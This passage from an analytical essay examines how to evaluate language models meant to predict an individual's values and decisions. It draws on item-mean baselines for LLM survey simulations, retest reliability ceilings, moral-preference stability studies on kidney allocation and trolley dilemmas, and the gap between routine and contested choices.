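The twins looked somewhat better on the correlation across people, which averaged 0.20 for the full record, 0.15 for demographics and 0.08 for the empty prompt. The record helped the model tell people apart, but only weakly. Peng and colleagues compare the strength of the relationship to that between height and intelligence.

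Park and colleagues' correlations are much higher, but they calculated them across questions for each participant, which makes a large difference in their personality results. With demographics alone, the model's estimates of a person's five main traits correlated 0.73 with that person's own scores. Its average error was still 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as giving everyone the sample average, so the correlation mostly reflected which traits people in general score higher on. With the interview and survey, the error fell to 0.47, compared with 0.30 for the participants' own retest, so in that case its estimates reflected something about the individuals.

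### Separating the person from the average answer

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 77 papers on language models as stand-ins for human respondents. Of the 52 that applied such models and supported their use, only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers over several questions, and none of the six reported an item-mean baseline. One of the six was the first version of Park and colleagues' study, but the latest version does compare its results with the sample's most common answer.

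Ahn and colleagues calculated the missing baseline for four public datasets: Twin-2K-500, the new studies by Peng and colleagues, the American National Election Studies (ANES), which is a political survey, and SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments. They scored the original researchers' models. The baseline for each participant was the average answer of other participants, so it excluded the answer being predicted.

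| Dataset | Language model | Item-mean baseline | Individual deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| New studies by Peng and colleagues | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The first two columns of figures give accuracy out of 100. The scoring rules differ between datasets, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. In every row, the baseline, which predicts the average answer and ignores everything about the individual, scored between 1.1 and 2.9 points higher than the model.

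The last column measures how well the model predicts the ways in which people differ from the average. Ahn and colleagues put every answer on a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted the average human answer to that question, both from what the person said and from what the model predicted. They then squared the correlation between the two sets of differences:

$$R^2_{\text{dm}} = \text{Corr}^2\big(z_{pi}-\bar z_i,\ \hat z_{pi}-\bar z_i\big)$$

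Here $z_{pi}$ is person $p$'s answer to item $i$, $\hat z_{pi}$ is the prediction, and $\bar z_i$ is the average human answer to that item. Exact predictions would give 100%, but so would predictions whose deviations from the average were all too small by the same factor. Even with this leniency, the models explained at most 10.8%.

The predictions explained little, but what they did explain was specific to each participant. Ahn and colleagues reassigned each participant's predictions in the studies by Peng and colleagues to another participant, and repeated this 10,000 times. The share explained fell from 4.4% to no more than 0.04%.

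#### Stable signal and noise

A low figure might only mean that people's answers changed too much over time for any model to predict them well. Twin-2K-500 can be used to check this because participants answered some of its questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. The part of a person's deviation that appears both times is stable signal, and the rest is noise. Ahn and colleagues estimated from 49 repeated questions that 61.2% of the variation in deviations was stable, which is the most a perfect predictor could have explained. The language model explained 5.3%, or about 9% of that maximum. Most of the variation it missed was therefore stable.

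The researchers then divided the stable signal in two, so that an answer has four parts:

$$\text{answer} = \text{item mean} + \text{general tendency} + \text{question-specific signal} + \text{noise}$$

Suppose people on average give 60 out of 100 when asked whether a family should sell property to pay for care. Maya tends to answer questions 4 points higher than other people, so we would expect her to give 64. Instead, she gives 30 one month and 34 the next. The stable gap of about 32 points from the expected answer is specific to this question, and the small change between months is noise.

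In Twin-2K-500, the general tendency accounted for 6.4 of the 61.2 percentage points and the question-specific signal for 54.8. The model recovered about a third of the general tendency but only about a tenth of the question-specific signal. The participants' own earlier answers to the same questions, which the model never saw, recovered 58% of the question-specific signal, and not all of it because those answers contained noise too. People's particular views were thus fairly predictable from their earlier answers to the same question, but Maya's agent has no earlier answer about the farm.

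#### More information, other models and fine-tuning

Richer descriptions helped a little. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, the share of deviations explained rose from 0.1% with no information to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record. Four other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, explained between 2.2% and 3.4% with the full record.

Fine-tuning on human answers reduced the question-specific signal that the model recovered. It fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points of the variation in the studies by Peng and colleagues, and from 5.7 to 0.5 in Twin-2K-500. But the predictions in the Peng studies came to look more human, because their spread rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread. As with the swapped predictions for A and E, a realistic variety of answers doesn't help if the model assigns them to the wrong people.

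Park and colleagues found the opposite. Fine-tuning raised a smaller model's accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%, the best result in their study. But they trained it on other participants' answers to the same questions it was tested on. SocSci210 shows how much this overlap can matter. One fine-tuned model explained 7.6% of deviations in the 170 studies used for its training, but only 0.7% in 40 studies it had not seen. A model without fine-tuning explained 1.8% in those 40 studies.

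A simple statistical method supports the same conclusion. Ahn and colleagues fitted a regression for each question, using other participants' data to learn how answers to it related to the rest of a person's record. It explained 9.0% of deviations in the studies by Peng and colleagues and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the language model. So the records contained more information about individuals than the language model extracted, at least for a method that could learn from other people's answers. A developer could not use this method for the question of what Maya should do with her farm, because nobody else has answered it.

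### How defenders of simulation can reply

The baseline arguably has an unfair advantage because it uses other people's answers to the same question. The language model does not receive those answers, and they would not exist for a new question. One team in the review left out such baselines for this reason. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to estimate public opinion before running a survey, since a model that comes close to the average answer is useful at that stage. The objection is weaker when the claim is that a model represents a particular person, because a score below the baseline leaves that claim unsupported, whatever information the baseline used.

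A second reply is that the results depend heavily on the questions. Ten of the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 asked whether participants supported particular policies. The model recovered about a quarter of the stable question-specific signal on these (13.4 of 55.7 percentage points), but less than a hundredth on 29 questions outside the policy task (0.4 of 49.7). The contrast was similar in ANES, where the model explained 21% of the variation in political ideology and 19% in party identification, but almost none in patriotism. Someone modeling values could fairly say that policy questions are the relevant ones, and that failures on other psychological tasks matter less.

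This also helps to explain why Park and colleagues' models beat the most common answer so clearly. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion and family, and so did their interviews. The newer language model accounts for only part of the lead, since GPT-4o with the interview and survey already scored 68.3%, nine points above the most common answer. On the economic games, which the interviews hardly covered, even the newer model did no better than the average. The two studies also use different scoring rules, so their results can't be compared exactly.

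The reply is more encouraging about predicting Maya's general outlook than her decisions about the farm. A record of her politics may support good predictions about a policy she has not considered, because political views tend to be correlated. But her attachment to a particular piece of land may be impossible to infer from the record. Ahn and colleagues could not tell whether the model failed on the other questions because the records lacked the relevant information or because it did not use information that was there. A developer would need to ask Maya more questions in the first case and improve the model in the second.

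Their analysis has other limits. They included only questions with ordered answers on a fixed scale, so they used 49 of the 126 questions in Twin-2K-500. They also scored models that other researchers had released, some of them several years old. Participants in the studies by Peng and colleagues answered each question once, so Ahn and colleagues had to assume that 61.2% of the variation was stable, as in Twin-2K-500. On that assumption, the model recovered 9% of the stable question-specific signal. If only 30% of the variation were stable, the same predictions would have recovered about 26%, which is better but still far too little for the model to substitute for the person.

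Squared correlations also make modest relationships look small. Explaining 4.4% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.21, and explaining 10.8% corresponds to one of 0.33. Such correlations might be useful to researchers who only need to know which of two groups is likely to be more favourable, but they are too weak for an agent that commits one person to a sale.

### The score of a single principal

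These figures are averages over many people, so Maya's own score could be higher or lower. Suppose the model correctly predicts 48 of her 60 held-out decisions, or 80%. With so few decisions, its long-run accuracy on similar ones could plausibly be from about 70% to 90%.

The evaluator also needs a baseline, which is harder to find for private decisions than for survey questions because there is no published average for a decision like whether to lend money to Maya's cousin. The evaluator could describe the 60 situations to a panel of strangers and ask what they would do in Maya's place. Suppose the panel's majority answer matches her decision 45 times, three fewer than the model's predictions do. If the panel and the model disagreed on nine cases and the model was right in six of them, flipping a fair coin to decide which was right in each case would give the model a lead at least that large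 about one time in four. The model's 80% score would then be weak evidence that it had learned anything about Maya in particular.

The test would improve with more decisions and with more informative ones. The most informative cases are those that split the panel evenly, because the average answer then does little to predict Maya's. Models also tend to be less accurate on these cases. The evaluator shouldn't look only at decisions where Maya went against the majority, because a model that always predicted the unpopular option would get all of them right. The evaluator has to count both how many of her departures from the majority the model predicted and how many times it wrongly predicted one.

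The developer can also build models from several other people's records in the same way and have each predict Maya's 60 decisions. If those models do as well as her own, her record has contributed nothing. This adapts Ahn and colleagues' reassignment test to one person and does not require a panel. It works best if the other people resemble Maya in age, background and politics, since otherwise her model might predict better only because it reflects the kind of person she is.

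If Maya's model passes these checks, it has learned something about how she decides matters like those in the test, but its average score is still a poor guide to any one decision. When Ahn and colleagues analysed the size of the errors in the studies by Peng and colleagues, differences between participants accounted for only 5% of the variation and differences between questions for 10%. The remaining 85% came from particular combinations of person and question, together with noise. Few people were consistently easy or hard to predict. A model with a small average error for Maya could therefore be badly wrong about the farm, and it would be hard to tell this from her other 60 decisions.

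## Repeat testing of the same person

Because Maya's answers vary, even a perfect model of her values would sometimes predict her answer incorrectly. Normalised accuracy is meant to allow for this by dividing the model's accuracy by her retest agreement, but it can make a mediocre model look nearly perfect.

### The ceiling for an inconsistent person

Suppose Maya faces the same choice between A and B on many separate occasions. She picks A with probability $p$, which is at least one half, and no answer affects any other. A predictor that cannot tell in advance when she will pick B does best by always predicting A. This makes it right with probability $p$, which is therefore the accuracy ceiling for this question.

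Her retest agreement is lower than that. Two of her answers match if she picks A both times or B both times:

$$\text{retest agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If $p$ is 0.86, the ceiling is 86% but the retest agreement is only 75.9%. The best predictor always gives her usual answer, so it is wrong only when she departs from that answer on the occasion being scored. Retest agreement is lower because it compares two of her own answers, and either one may depart from her usual answer.

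Dividing by 75.9% therefore gives odd results:

| Predictor | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives her usual answer | 86% | 113% |
| Right 65% of the time | 65% | 86% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 66% |

Normalised accuracy is above 100% for a perfect model and 66% for a coin flip. In raw accuracy, the model in the middle row has covered only 15 of the 36 points between the coin flip and the ceiling, or 42%, but its normalised accuracy of 86% makes it look as if little remains to be learned.

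Published figures have the same problem. Toubia and colleagues' digital twins reached 88% of their participants' retest accuracy, which was 81.7%. Random guessing scored 59.2% on the same questions, or 72% of the retest accuracy. The twins therefore closed a little over half of the gap between guessing and the participants' own consistency.

With more than one question, retest agreement no longer determines the ceiling exactly. Suppose Maya's answers match on 80% of a set of two-option questions. She may be fully consistent on 60% of the questions and have no leaning on the other 40%, where half her answers match by chance, which makes the ceiling 80%. Or she may be slightly inconsistent on every question and give her usual answer about 89% of the time, which makes the ceiling 89%. Two rounds of answers can't distinguish these cases, but further rounds can, because in the first case her answers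 would keep changing on the same questions.

In general, the ceiling on a model's accuracy lies between the retest agreement and its square root, however many options the questions have. Retest agreement was 79.5% for the survey answers that Park and colleagues collected, so the ceiling was between 79.5% and 89%. Their best prompted model was right on 72.8% of questions, which may be as little as 82% of the highest possible accuracy rather than the reported 92%.

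These calculations assume that the two answers are independent, but memory makes them dependent. Suppose Maya, still with $p$ at 0.86, remembers half of her earlier answers and repeats them to be consistent. Her retest agreement rises from 75.9% to 88%, which is above the true ceiling, although her first answers were no easier to predict than before. A perfect predictor would now score 98% instead of 113%. If she remembered everything, her agreement would be 100% even on questions where she had first picked at random. A long gap between tests reduces the effect of memory, but it also gives her time to change her mind, which lowers the agreement.

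### Kidney choices repeated over two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same moral questions many times. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. There were ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of patients. Study One recruited 30 people and described the patients by four features. Study Two recruited 82 and used five features: years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant, and obesity. The researchers analysed data from the 19 people in Study One and the 52 in Study Two who answered at least half of the questions.

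Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once per session in Study One and twice per session in Study Two. To make the repeats hard to recognise, the researchers changed which patient appeared on the left and the order of the features. They then calculated each participant's response stability, the percentage of a pair's presentations on which the participant chose their more frequent choice. This measure cannot fall below 50%, and even random choices usually score higher. Someone who chose by coin flip on 20 presentations would score 59% on average.

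In Study Two, response stability was between 99.0% and 99.6% on the three repeated pairs that almost everyone agreed on, and between 85.8% and 87.9% on the other three, which were contested. In one contested pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years, while the second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. The patients also differed in weight and expected working hours. Participants chose the first patient 52.9% of the time.

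Although the split was close to even, response stability on this pair was 86.4%, far above the 59% expected from coin flips. Most of the disagreement was between people who each had a fairly steady view, so a value model would have something about the individual to predict. People also differed greatly in how steady they were. On each contested pair, between 15 and 23 participants chose the same patient every time, while three or four divided their choices almost evenly. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer to any of the six pairs.

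The difference was smaller in Study One, where stability was about 99% on the uncontested pairs and 89.7% on the one pair that really divided participants. On two other pairs that the researchers had expected to be controversial, agreement between participants was 92% and stability was 94% to 95%.

Haste does not seem to explain the changes. In Study Two, participants took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 for the pair described above. A window also asked them to confirm each choice, and they changed it less than 2% of the time, so accidental choices were probably rare. The number of differences they had to compare does not explain the changes alone either, because one of the pairs with 99% stability differed on all five features.

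The best explanation Boerstler and colleagues found for unstable answers was that the participant valued the two patients almost equally. They fitted weights to each participant's choices, as in the weighted sum described at the start, and calculated the gap between the two patients' scores. On the contested pairs, answers were less stable when the gap was smaller (the correlation between gap and stability was 0.43). The weights came partly from the repeated answers, which could have produced some of this correlation. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of kidney choices, fitted the weights only to pairs that did not repeat and again found less stability where the scores were close.

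A developer learns most about the exact weights a person uses from close pairs, because nearly any plausible weights predict the answers to easy ones. If Maya's answers are least stable on the closest pairs, a developer who asks each question once will learn her weights from her least reliable answers.

#### Models fitted to different sessions

Boerstler and colleagues also used the pairs that did not repeat, by fitting a separate model to each session of each participant. They had every model predict the answers to all 5.76 million possible pairs in Study Two and counted how often two models of the same person agreed. For comparison, they fitted one model to each participant's complete record and compared these models between people. They also fitted models to artificial answers from a fixed rule, which gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, broke ties by the number of dependents,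 and so on through the features.

| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Two sessions of the same participant | 79.6% |
| Two different participants | 73.4% |
| Two sets of answers from the fixed rule | 88.6% |

The artificial rule in the last row never changes, yet models of it still disagreed on 11.4% of pairs because 60 choices are too few to reveal a rule completely. So more than half of the 20.4% disagreement between a participant's own sessions might have arisen even if that participant had been perfectly consistent. The researchers treat the remaining nine points as evidence that people changed how they decided. That is plausible, but people may follow more complicated rules than the artificial one, and a complicated rule would be harder to recover from 60 choices even if people followed it consistently.

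Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with one another (79.6% versus 73.4%). The comparison understates the difference because each model of a single session had 60 choices to learn from, whereas the models of different people had up to 600. The single-session models therefore contained more error from small samples. With equal amounts of data, the difference would probably have been larger.

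#### A larger group

Keswani and colleagues studied 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. Each session presented 60 pairs of patients described by eight features. Participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, and did so more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Most of the 1,410 people who started dropped out or failed attention checks, so the remaining 404 may be more careful than average.

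Keswani and colleagues also tested how instability affects prediction. They trained a small neural network on 80% of each participant's choices and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because less consistent choices are harder for any model to predict, but the error rate alone does not show how much. For the least stable group, the errors also tended to grow with the number of choices made since training. Random inconsistency would not cause this unless it became more frequent, so either some people's views were moving in a particular direction or they became more careless as the study went on.

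### Moral dilemmas a week and four years apart

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) retested people on six sacrificial dilemmas instead of choices between two patients. In each dilemma, a character can cause one person's death to save five. The 288 participants rated whether the character should do it on a scale from 1 to 7, then rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names between rounds so that fewer participants would remember having read the stories.

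About half of the ratings changed after a week. On average, 14% of participants moved from "should" to "should not" or the reverse, with a range of 8% to 20% across dilemmas. Another 11% moved onto or off the neutral midpoint, so about a quarter of the verdicts changed. The switches between sides were spread across many participants. In total, 54% switched at least once, most of them on only one or two dilemmas.

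The correlation between the two rounds averaged 0.66. This implies a ceiling on how well a model can predict ratings, much like the ceiling for choices. If each rating consists of a stable part plus independent noise, the retest correlation equals the share of the variation that is stable. A perfect predictor of the stable part would have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.66}$, or 0.81, with any single round of ratings. This is higher than the retest correlation because the predictions contain no noise, whereas both rounds of ratings do. Ahn and colleagues reasoned the same way when they treated the stable 61.2% of the variation as the most that a model could explain.

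Unstable answers seem unlikely to be peculiar to sacrificial dilemmas, even though these are stranger than ordinary moral questions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong reviewed earlier retests of a questionnaire about general moral principles, which found correlations from 0.46 to 0.82, though those studies used different scales and intervals. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) compared sacrificial dilemmas more directly with two moral questionnaires and found them about equally stable.

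A week or two is short compared with the age of some of the decisions in Maya's record, but retests over years are much rarer. *When Friends' and Society's Expectations Collide* (Bollich, Hill and colleagues, 2016) analysed answers that Harvard students gave in the 1960s, in their first year and again in their last. The 16 dilemmas set loyalty to a friend against society's rules. In one, the student is a drama critic whose friend has written a bad play, and in another he catches a friend cheating in an exam he is supervising.

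Over the four years, the correlation was 0.53 for what the students would do and 0.52 for how obliged they felt to help the friend. These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.66 after a week, because Bollich and colleagues used a statistical model that removes much of the measurement error. Most of the shortfall from 1 should therefore reflect real change in how the students compared with one another. The students also became more willing to help the friend on average, which the correlation does not measure because it stays the same if everyone moves by an equal amount. The students were all young men at one university, at an age when people change a good deal, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly Maya's views would change. It does suggest that an evaluator should not use a two-week retest to justify relying on decisions she made years ago.

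### Why people change their answers

Maya might answer the same question differently the second time because of noise, indifference, a change of mind, or something she learned from taking the test. All four lower her retest agreement, but a developer should respond to each differently.

Noise includes misreadings, tiredness and passing moods. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite experiments linking moral judgment to influences such as alcohol and bad smells, along with contrary findings for each. A value model should not copy this kind of variation. If Maya refuses a loan one time in seven because she is tired, an agent that refused one loan in seven at random would represent her worse than one that always gave her usual answer. Repeating the question gives the evaluator a much better record to score against. If she gives her usual answer with a probability of 0.86 each time, the majority of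 three independent answers will match it 95% of the time.

Someone who is indifferent between two options can choose differently each time without being inconsistent in her values. Boerstler and colleagues raise this possibility for the closest pairs of patients. When a person is indifferent, the model should give a probability near one half or report that either option is acceptable, and the evaluator should not count a mismatch as an error. A test that forces a choice hides indifference, so it is better to let Maya say she has no preference. Boerstler and colleagues add that the people affected by a decision are not indifferent to it. Even if Maya doesn't mind whether the farm goes to a neighbour or a developer, her brother might.

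If Maya has changed her mind, her old answers no longer show what she thinks, and the developer should give more weight to recent ones. Dividing by retest agreement would be a mistake here, because it would raise the model's score even when its predictions were out of date. A real change should also last. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested this by inviting participants back for a third round and analysing the answers of the 241 who completed it and passed an attention check. People who had changed their verdict on a dilemma between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of changing it in the third as those who had not. That pattern would be expected from noise or indifference rather than lasting changes of mind.

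Other results in the same study also suggest that most changed verdicts were not genuine changes of mind. Only 16% of participants said that they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and they accounted for about a fifth of the changed verdicts. Scores on tests of reflective thinking were weak predictors of who would change. However, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong admit that people often misreport the causes of their own judgments, and participants had little reason to reconsider a story about a trolley. Maya has strong reasons to reconsider the farm, so she may genuinely change her mind more often.

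Finally, repeated questions can help people form a view. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, the more stable participants gradually relied on fewer features of the patients. The choices alone don't show whether they were working out what mattered to them, which would make their last answers the best guide, or getting tired and looking only at the most important number, which would make their first answers better. Answers to the sacrificial dilemmas also agreed more closely between the second and third rounds (0.74) than between the first and second (0.66). Participants might have settled into a view or remembered more of their answers, or the more consistent ones might have been more likely to come back. To check for learning, an evaluator could keep some of Maya's questions for the last session and see whether her answers are closer to those she gave to similar questions in the first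 round or in the latest one.

A long series of answers helps to separate the causes. If Maya says "keep" twice and then "sell" in every later session, she has probably changed her mind, whereas scattered answers suggest noise or indifference. Four or five answers to one question are too few, since coin flips could easily produce either pattern. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. Maya could explain, for example, that she switched after learning what the care home costs. Her explanation would not prove that the cost changed her mind, but the evaluator could test it by asking about a cheaper home.

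### A ceiling for a decision that happens once

Nobody can measure Maya's retest agreement on the farm. She has not yet answered the question, and by the time she answers it again, she will have already thought about it and perhaps told her brother. Once the land is sold, she cannot make the decision again. The evaluator therefore has to estimate a ceiling from similar cases, and the choice of cases largely determines the result. The uncontested kidney pairs would give a ceiling of about 99%, and the contested ones about 86% to 88%.

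Contested cases are the better source, but the kidney participants had nothing at stake and usually answered within about ten seconds, while Maya will have weeks to think. More thought might steady her answer, or she might keep finding considerations on both sides. A more informative test would be to write several dilemmas about other families, each with property, an ill parent and a disagreement between siblings, and ask her about the same dilemmas in two or three sessions a few weeks apart. Her consistency on these would still be only an estimate of her consistency about the farm, and a handful of dilemmas would leave a wide margin of error.

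The evaluator could also estimate how stable Maya's answer would be from how close the options are. The evaluator would use the value model to score selling and keeping the farm, then check how stable she was on past choices with a similar gap. But this estimate relies on the model being validated. If the model omits her attachment to the land, it may score selling far above keeping, which would imply that she would choose to sell every time when in fact she is torn.

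## Comparisons of routine and contested choices

The decisions in Maya's held-out test come mostly from ordinary life, and the model may predict nearly all of them. But her family won't need an agent to settle matters they all agree on, so disputes will make up a much larger share of the agent's work than of her recorded decisions.

### How the mixture of cases changes the score

Suppose that 90% of the decisions in a test are routine and 10% are contested, and that the model correctly predicts 98% of the routine ones and 60% of the contested ones. Its overall accuracy is

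$$0.9 \times 98\% + 0.1 \times 60\% = 94.2\%$$

The same model is right 79% of the time if half of the cases that reach the agent are contested, and 60% if all of them are. Its accuracy is lower than in the test only because more of the cases are contested, and those are harder.

An evaluator cannot work out the 60% accuracy on contested choices from the overall 94.2%. A model that predicted every routine choice and 42% of the contested ones would also score 94.2%, as would one that predicted 93.6% of the routine choices and all of the contested ones. A developer who chose the model with the higher overall score could even give Maya the one that is worse at predicting contested choices. For example, a model that is right on 99% of routine choices and 55% of contested ones scores 94.6%, while one that is right on 97% and 70% scores 94.3%.

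In some disputes that reach an agent, the principal's choice is not hard to predict. Maya's brother may be stubborn, or mistaken about what the care home costs, while Maya has no doubts. Disagreement with other people and conflict between the principal's own values cause different problems for a value model. If Maya is certain but most people would decide differently, data about their views is little help in predicting her choice, though information about Maya may be enough. An accurate model of her values could still fail to predict her choice when she is torn.

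Contested choices are the best test of whether a model has learned something about the person. In the study by Boerstler and colleagues, guessing the majority's choice was right more than 99% of the time on the three uncontested pairs of kidney patients, but only 53%, 63% and 72% of the time on the three contested pairs. On those contested pairs, a model that predicted each participant's usual answer would have been right 16 to 34 percentage points more often.

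### Routine choices do not fix the weights

A model can predict every routine choice and still have the principal's priorities backwards. Suppose Maya cares about two things, her father's care and the family's property, and the model scores a proposed action from −1 to +1 on how much it harms or helps each. It predicts that she will take the action if the weighted sum of the two scores is positive. One candidate model gives care a weight of 0.8 and property 0.2, and another reverses the weights.

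| Proposed action | Care | Property | Score with weights (0.8, 0.2) | Score with weights (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the roof of her father's farmhouse | +1 | +1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Add a downstairs bathroom for him | +1 | +0.5 | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| Lend his savings to a cousin, secured on the farm | −0.5 | −1 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Sell the farm to pay for the care home | +1 | −1 | +0.6 | −0.6 |

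Both models predict that Maya will repair the roof, add the bathroom and refuse the loan. They disagree only about the farm, where her two values conflict. Their scores for the bathroom and the loan also differ, but her record shows only what she did, not how strongly she favoured it. A thousand more routine decisions like these would not help the developer choose between the models. A fitting program would still produce a set of weights, but these would depend on its built-in assumptions as well as on Maya's decisions. A language model given the same record might instead predict what people usually do.

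Past conflicts between the two values do help. Let $w$ be the weight on care and $1-w$ the weight on property. If an action improves care by $a$ and damages property by $b$, the model predicts that Maya will go ahead when $wa > (1-w)b$, which is the same as

$$w > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

Suppose she once sold her grandfather's tractor to pay for her father's hearing aids, for a gain of 0.7 in care and a loss of 0.3 in property. Her weight on care must then be above 0.3, which rules out the model that gives care only 0.2. But selling the farm, with $a$ and $b$ both equal to 1, requires a weight above 0.5. Someone with a weight of 0.4 would sell the tractor and keep the farm. The severity of past conflicts therefore matters as well as their number, and an evaluator may need to design new cases that separate the remaining models.

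Language models can make this kind of mistake in practice. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) compared the choices of several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with people's choices. In one experiment, 289 people and the models chose between eight imaginary patients, two at a time. Each patient was young or old, drank rarely or often, and was either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. Every model ranked the same two patients top and the same two bottom as people did. However, people tended to put age before drinking, and many of the models did the reverse.

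Such a difference can barely show in an overall score. One person might always decide by age, then drinking, then health, and another by drinking, then age, then health. They would disagree only when a young frequent drinker is up against an old person who rarely drinks, which happens in 4 of the 28 possible pairs. They would therefore agree on 86% of pairs, even though they rank age and drinking in opposite order.

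Dickerson and colleagues also gave the models the contested and uncontested pairs from Boerstler and colleagues' study. On the uncontested pairs, where typically more than 90% of people chose the same patient, the models chose that patient too. On the contested pairs, most models often chose the patient most people had rejected. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life gained and the hours a patient could work, and less to time on the waiting list. These differences were consistent in direction, which suggests different priorities rather than random answers.

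This comparison of general-purpose models with a group of people is only indirect evidence about a model built for one person. When people split 53% to 47% between two patients, choosing the less popular one is hardly an error. Newer models may have different priorities, but a developer would still have to test them on cases where those priorities conflict.

### Different reasoning behind the same answer

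The example with two weights assumes that the developer has identified the right values and that Maya adds them up. In the interviews by Keswani and colleagues, people who chose the same patient often reached that choice in different ways. In one comparison, the first patient had one more dependent, would gain at least five more years of life and had a normal weight. The second patient had waited two years longer and would be able to work more hours. Fourteen of the 20 participants chose the first patient.

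One participant disregarded work hours and waiting time and decided quickly, because everything else favoured the first patient. Another counted three advantages for the first patient against two for the second, and added that dependents and years of life mattered more. A third thought a two-year difference in waiting time was too small to matter and decided by years of life. A record of their choices would show three identical answers. If the second patient had waited ten years longer instead of two, the participant who ignored waiting time would presumably have given the same answer, but the one who dismissed the two-year difference might not have.

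In a harder comparison, one patient had a dependent and would gain 10 years of life, while the other had no dependents and would gain 20. One participant, unable to decide, went by the years of life and chose the second patient. Another felt that the advantages cancelled out and chose the first, who had waited longer. A third also chose the first, reasoning that 10 more years could mean leaving behind a young adult instead of a child, but said they would lose sleep over the decision.

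When every feature that mattered to a participant favoured one patient, the participant usually decided quickly and did not say which feature mattered most. Keswani and colleagues learned more about people's priorities from comparisons that forced a trade-off. A developer who asked Maya to explain her routine choices could therefore collect many sincere explanations and still not know whether she puts care or property first.

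People can also value the same feature for different reasons. Some participants favoured patients who had waited longest because they thought those patients were in the most urgent need, some because those patients had suffered longest, and some because it was their turn. These reasons usually lead to the same choice, but they lead to different choices when the newest patient on the list is also the closest to death. One participant, who cared about waiting time, said that a new patient with a year to live should come before someone in less need who had waited ten years.

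Maya's record could hide a similar difference. She has always paid her father's bills on time, but she might do so because she wants him to be comfortable or because she promised to. Suppose she also promised him never to sell the land. She may sell the farm if her reason is his comfort, but may refuse if it is keeping her promises. A developer who included only care and property in the model would have left out promise-keeping, which decides the matter, and could not make up for it by adjusting the two weights.

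Even when a model includes the right features, the importance of one can depend on another. Two participants thought dependents should count only if they were young, or if the patient was young enough for that to be likely. A model that adds a fixed amount for each dependent could predict these participants' choices well when every dependent was a small child, but it would wrongly count grown-up children.

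Some participants also changed their opinions or doubted their judgment. Two reversed their view of whether dependents matter when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Four said they needed more information about the patients, and Keswani and colleagues note that someone who fills such gaps with different assumptions on different days will give inconsistent answers. The farm dilemma has many such gaps. Maya may not know whether her father would settle in the care home, or whether her brother would spend his share of the money on their father. A value model could have her priorities right and still predict the wrong decision because she assumed something different about the facts.

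Keswani and colleagues relied on what people said about their reasoning, which may differ from how they really decided. They gave each participant only three comparisons, too few to check whether the explanations would have predicted later choices. The interviews are better evidence that people can reach the same answer through different kinds of reasoning than of how common each kind is.

### Higher stakes

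Maya had little at stake in most of her recorded decisions, and an evaluator who wants more contested cases will probably have to invent them. Whether the cases are recorded or invented, the model learns from situations in which she had less to lose than she does with the farm.

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* tested whether answers to imaginary dilemmas carry over to real ones. According to Bialek (2019), 208 participants first said whether they would sacrifice one person to save five in versions of the trolley problem. Later, some imagined choosing between shocking one mouse and letting five be shocked, while others faced that choice for real. The shocks were fake, but the participants did not know this.

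People who only imagined the mice were twice as likely to refrain from shocking the single mouse as people who faced real ones. Participants' answers to the trolley problems did not predict what they did with the real mice, but did predict some of what they felt and thought about the decision. Similarly, Maya's questionnaire answers might show how painful she would find selling the farm, but not whether she would sell it.

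If real stakes make most people more willing to cause a small harm to prevent a larger one, a developer can adjust all of the model's predictions in that direction. But no uniform adjustment would help if people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas do not show who will refrain from causing the small harm when the stakes are real.

The prediction may have failed because the subject changed along with the stakes. The participants had answered questions about killing people and then had to decide about shocking mice. Someone might refuse to sacrifice a person under any circumstances and still shock a mouse without hesitation. Colman, Gold and Pulford note these changes in their commentary, *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, and add that earlier studies had already compared imaginary and real trolley problems. The comparison between imaginary and real mice avoids the change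 of subject, but it used different people for each, so it cannot show how any individual's answer would have changed.

Bialek and two co-authors also reject the conclusion that imaginary dilemmas reveal little about real moral decisions. Bostyn and Arne Roets (2019) reply that they based their claim of a difference on three findings, including the higher rate of choices that minimised total harm. Bostyn's later experiment used human volunteers as the victims, so the imaginary and real choices no longer differed in whether people or mice would be harmed, and it found a modest relationship between the two kinds of choice. Together, the experiments suggest that Maya's answers to invented dilemmas would carry some information about what she would do, but less than a high score on those dilemmas implies.

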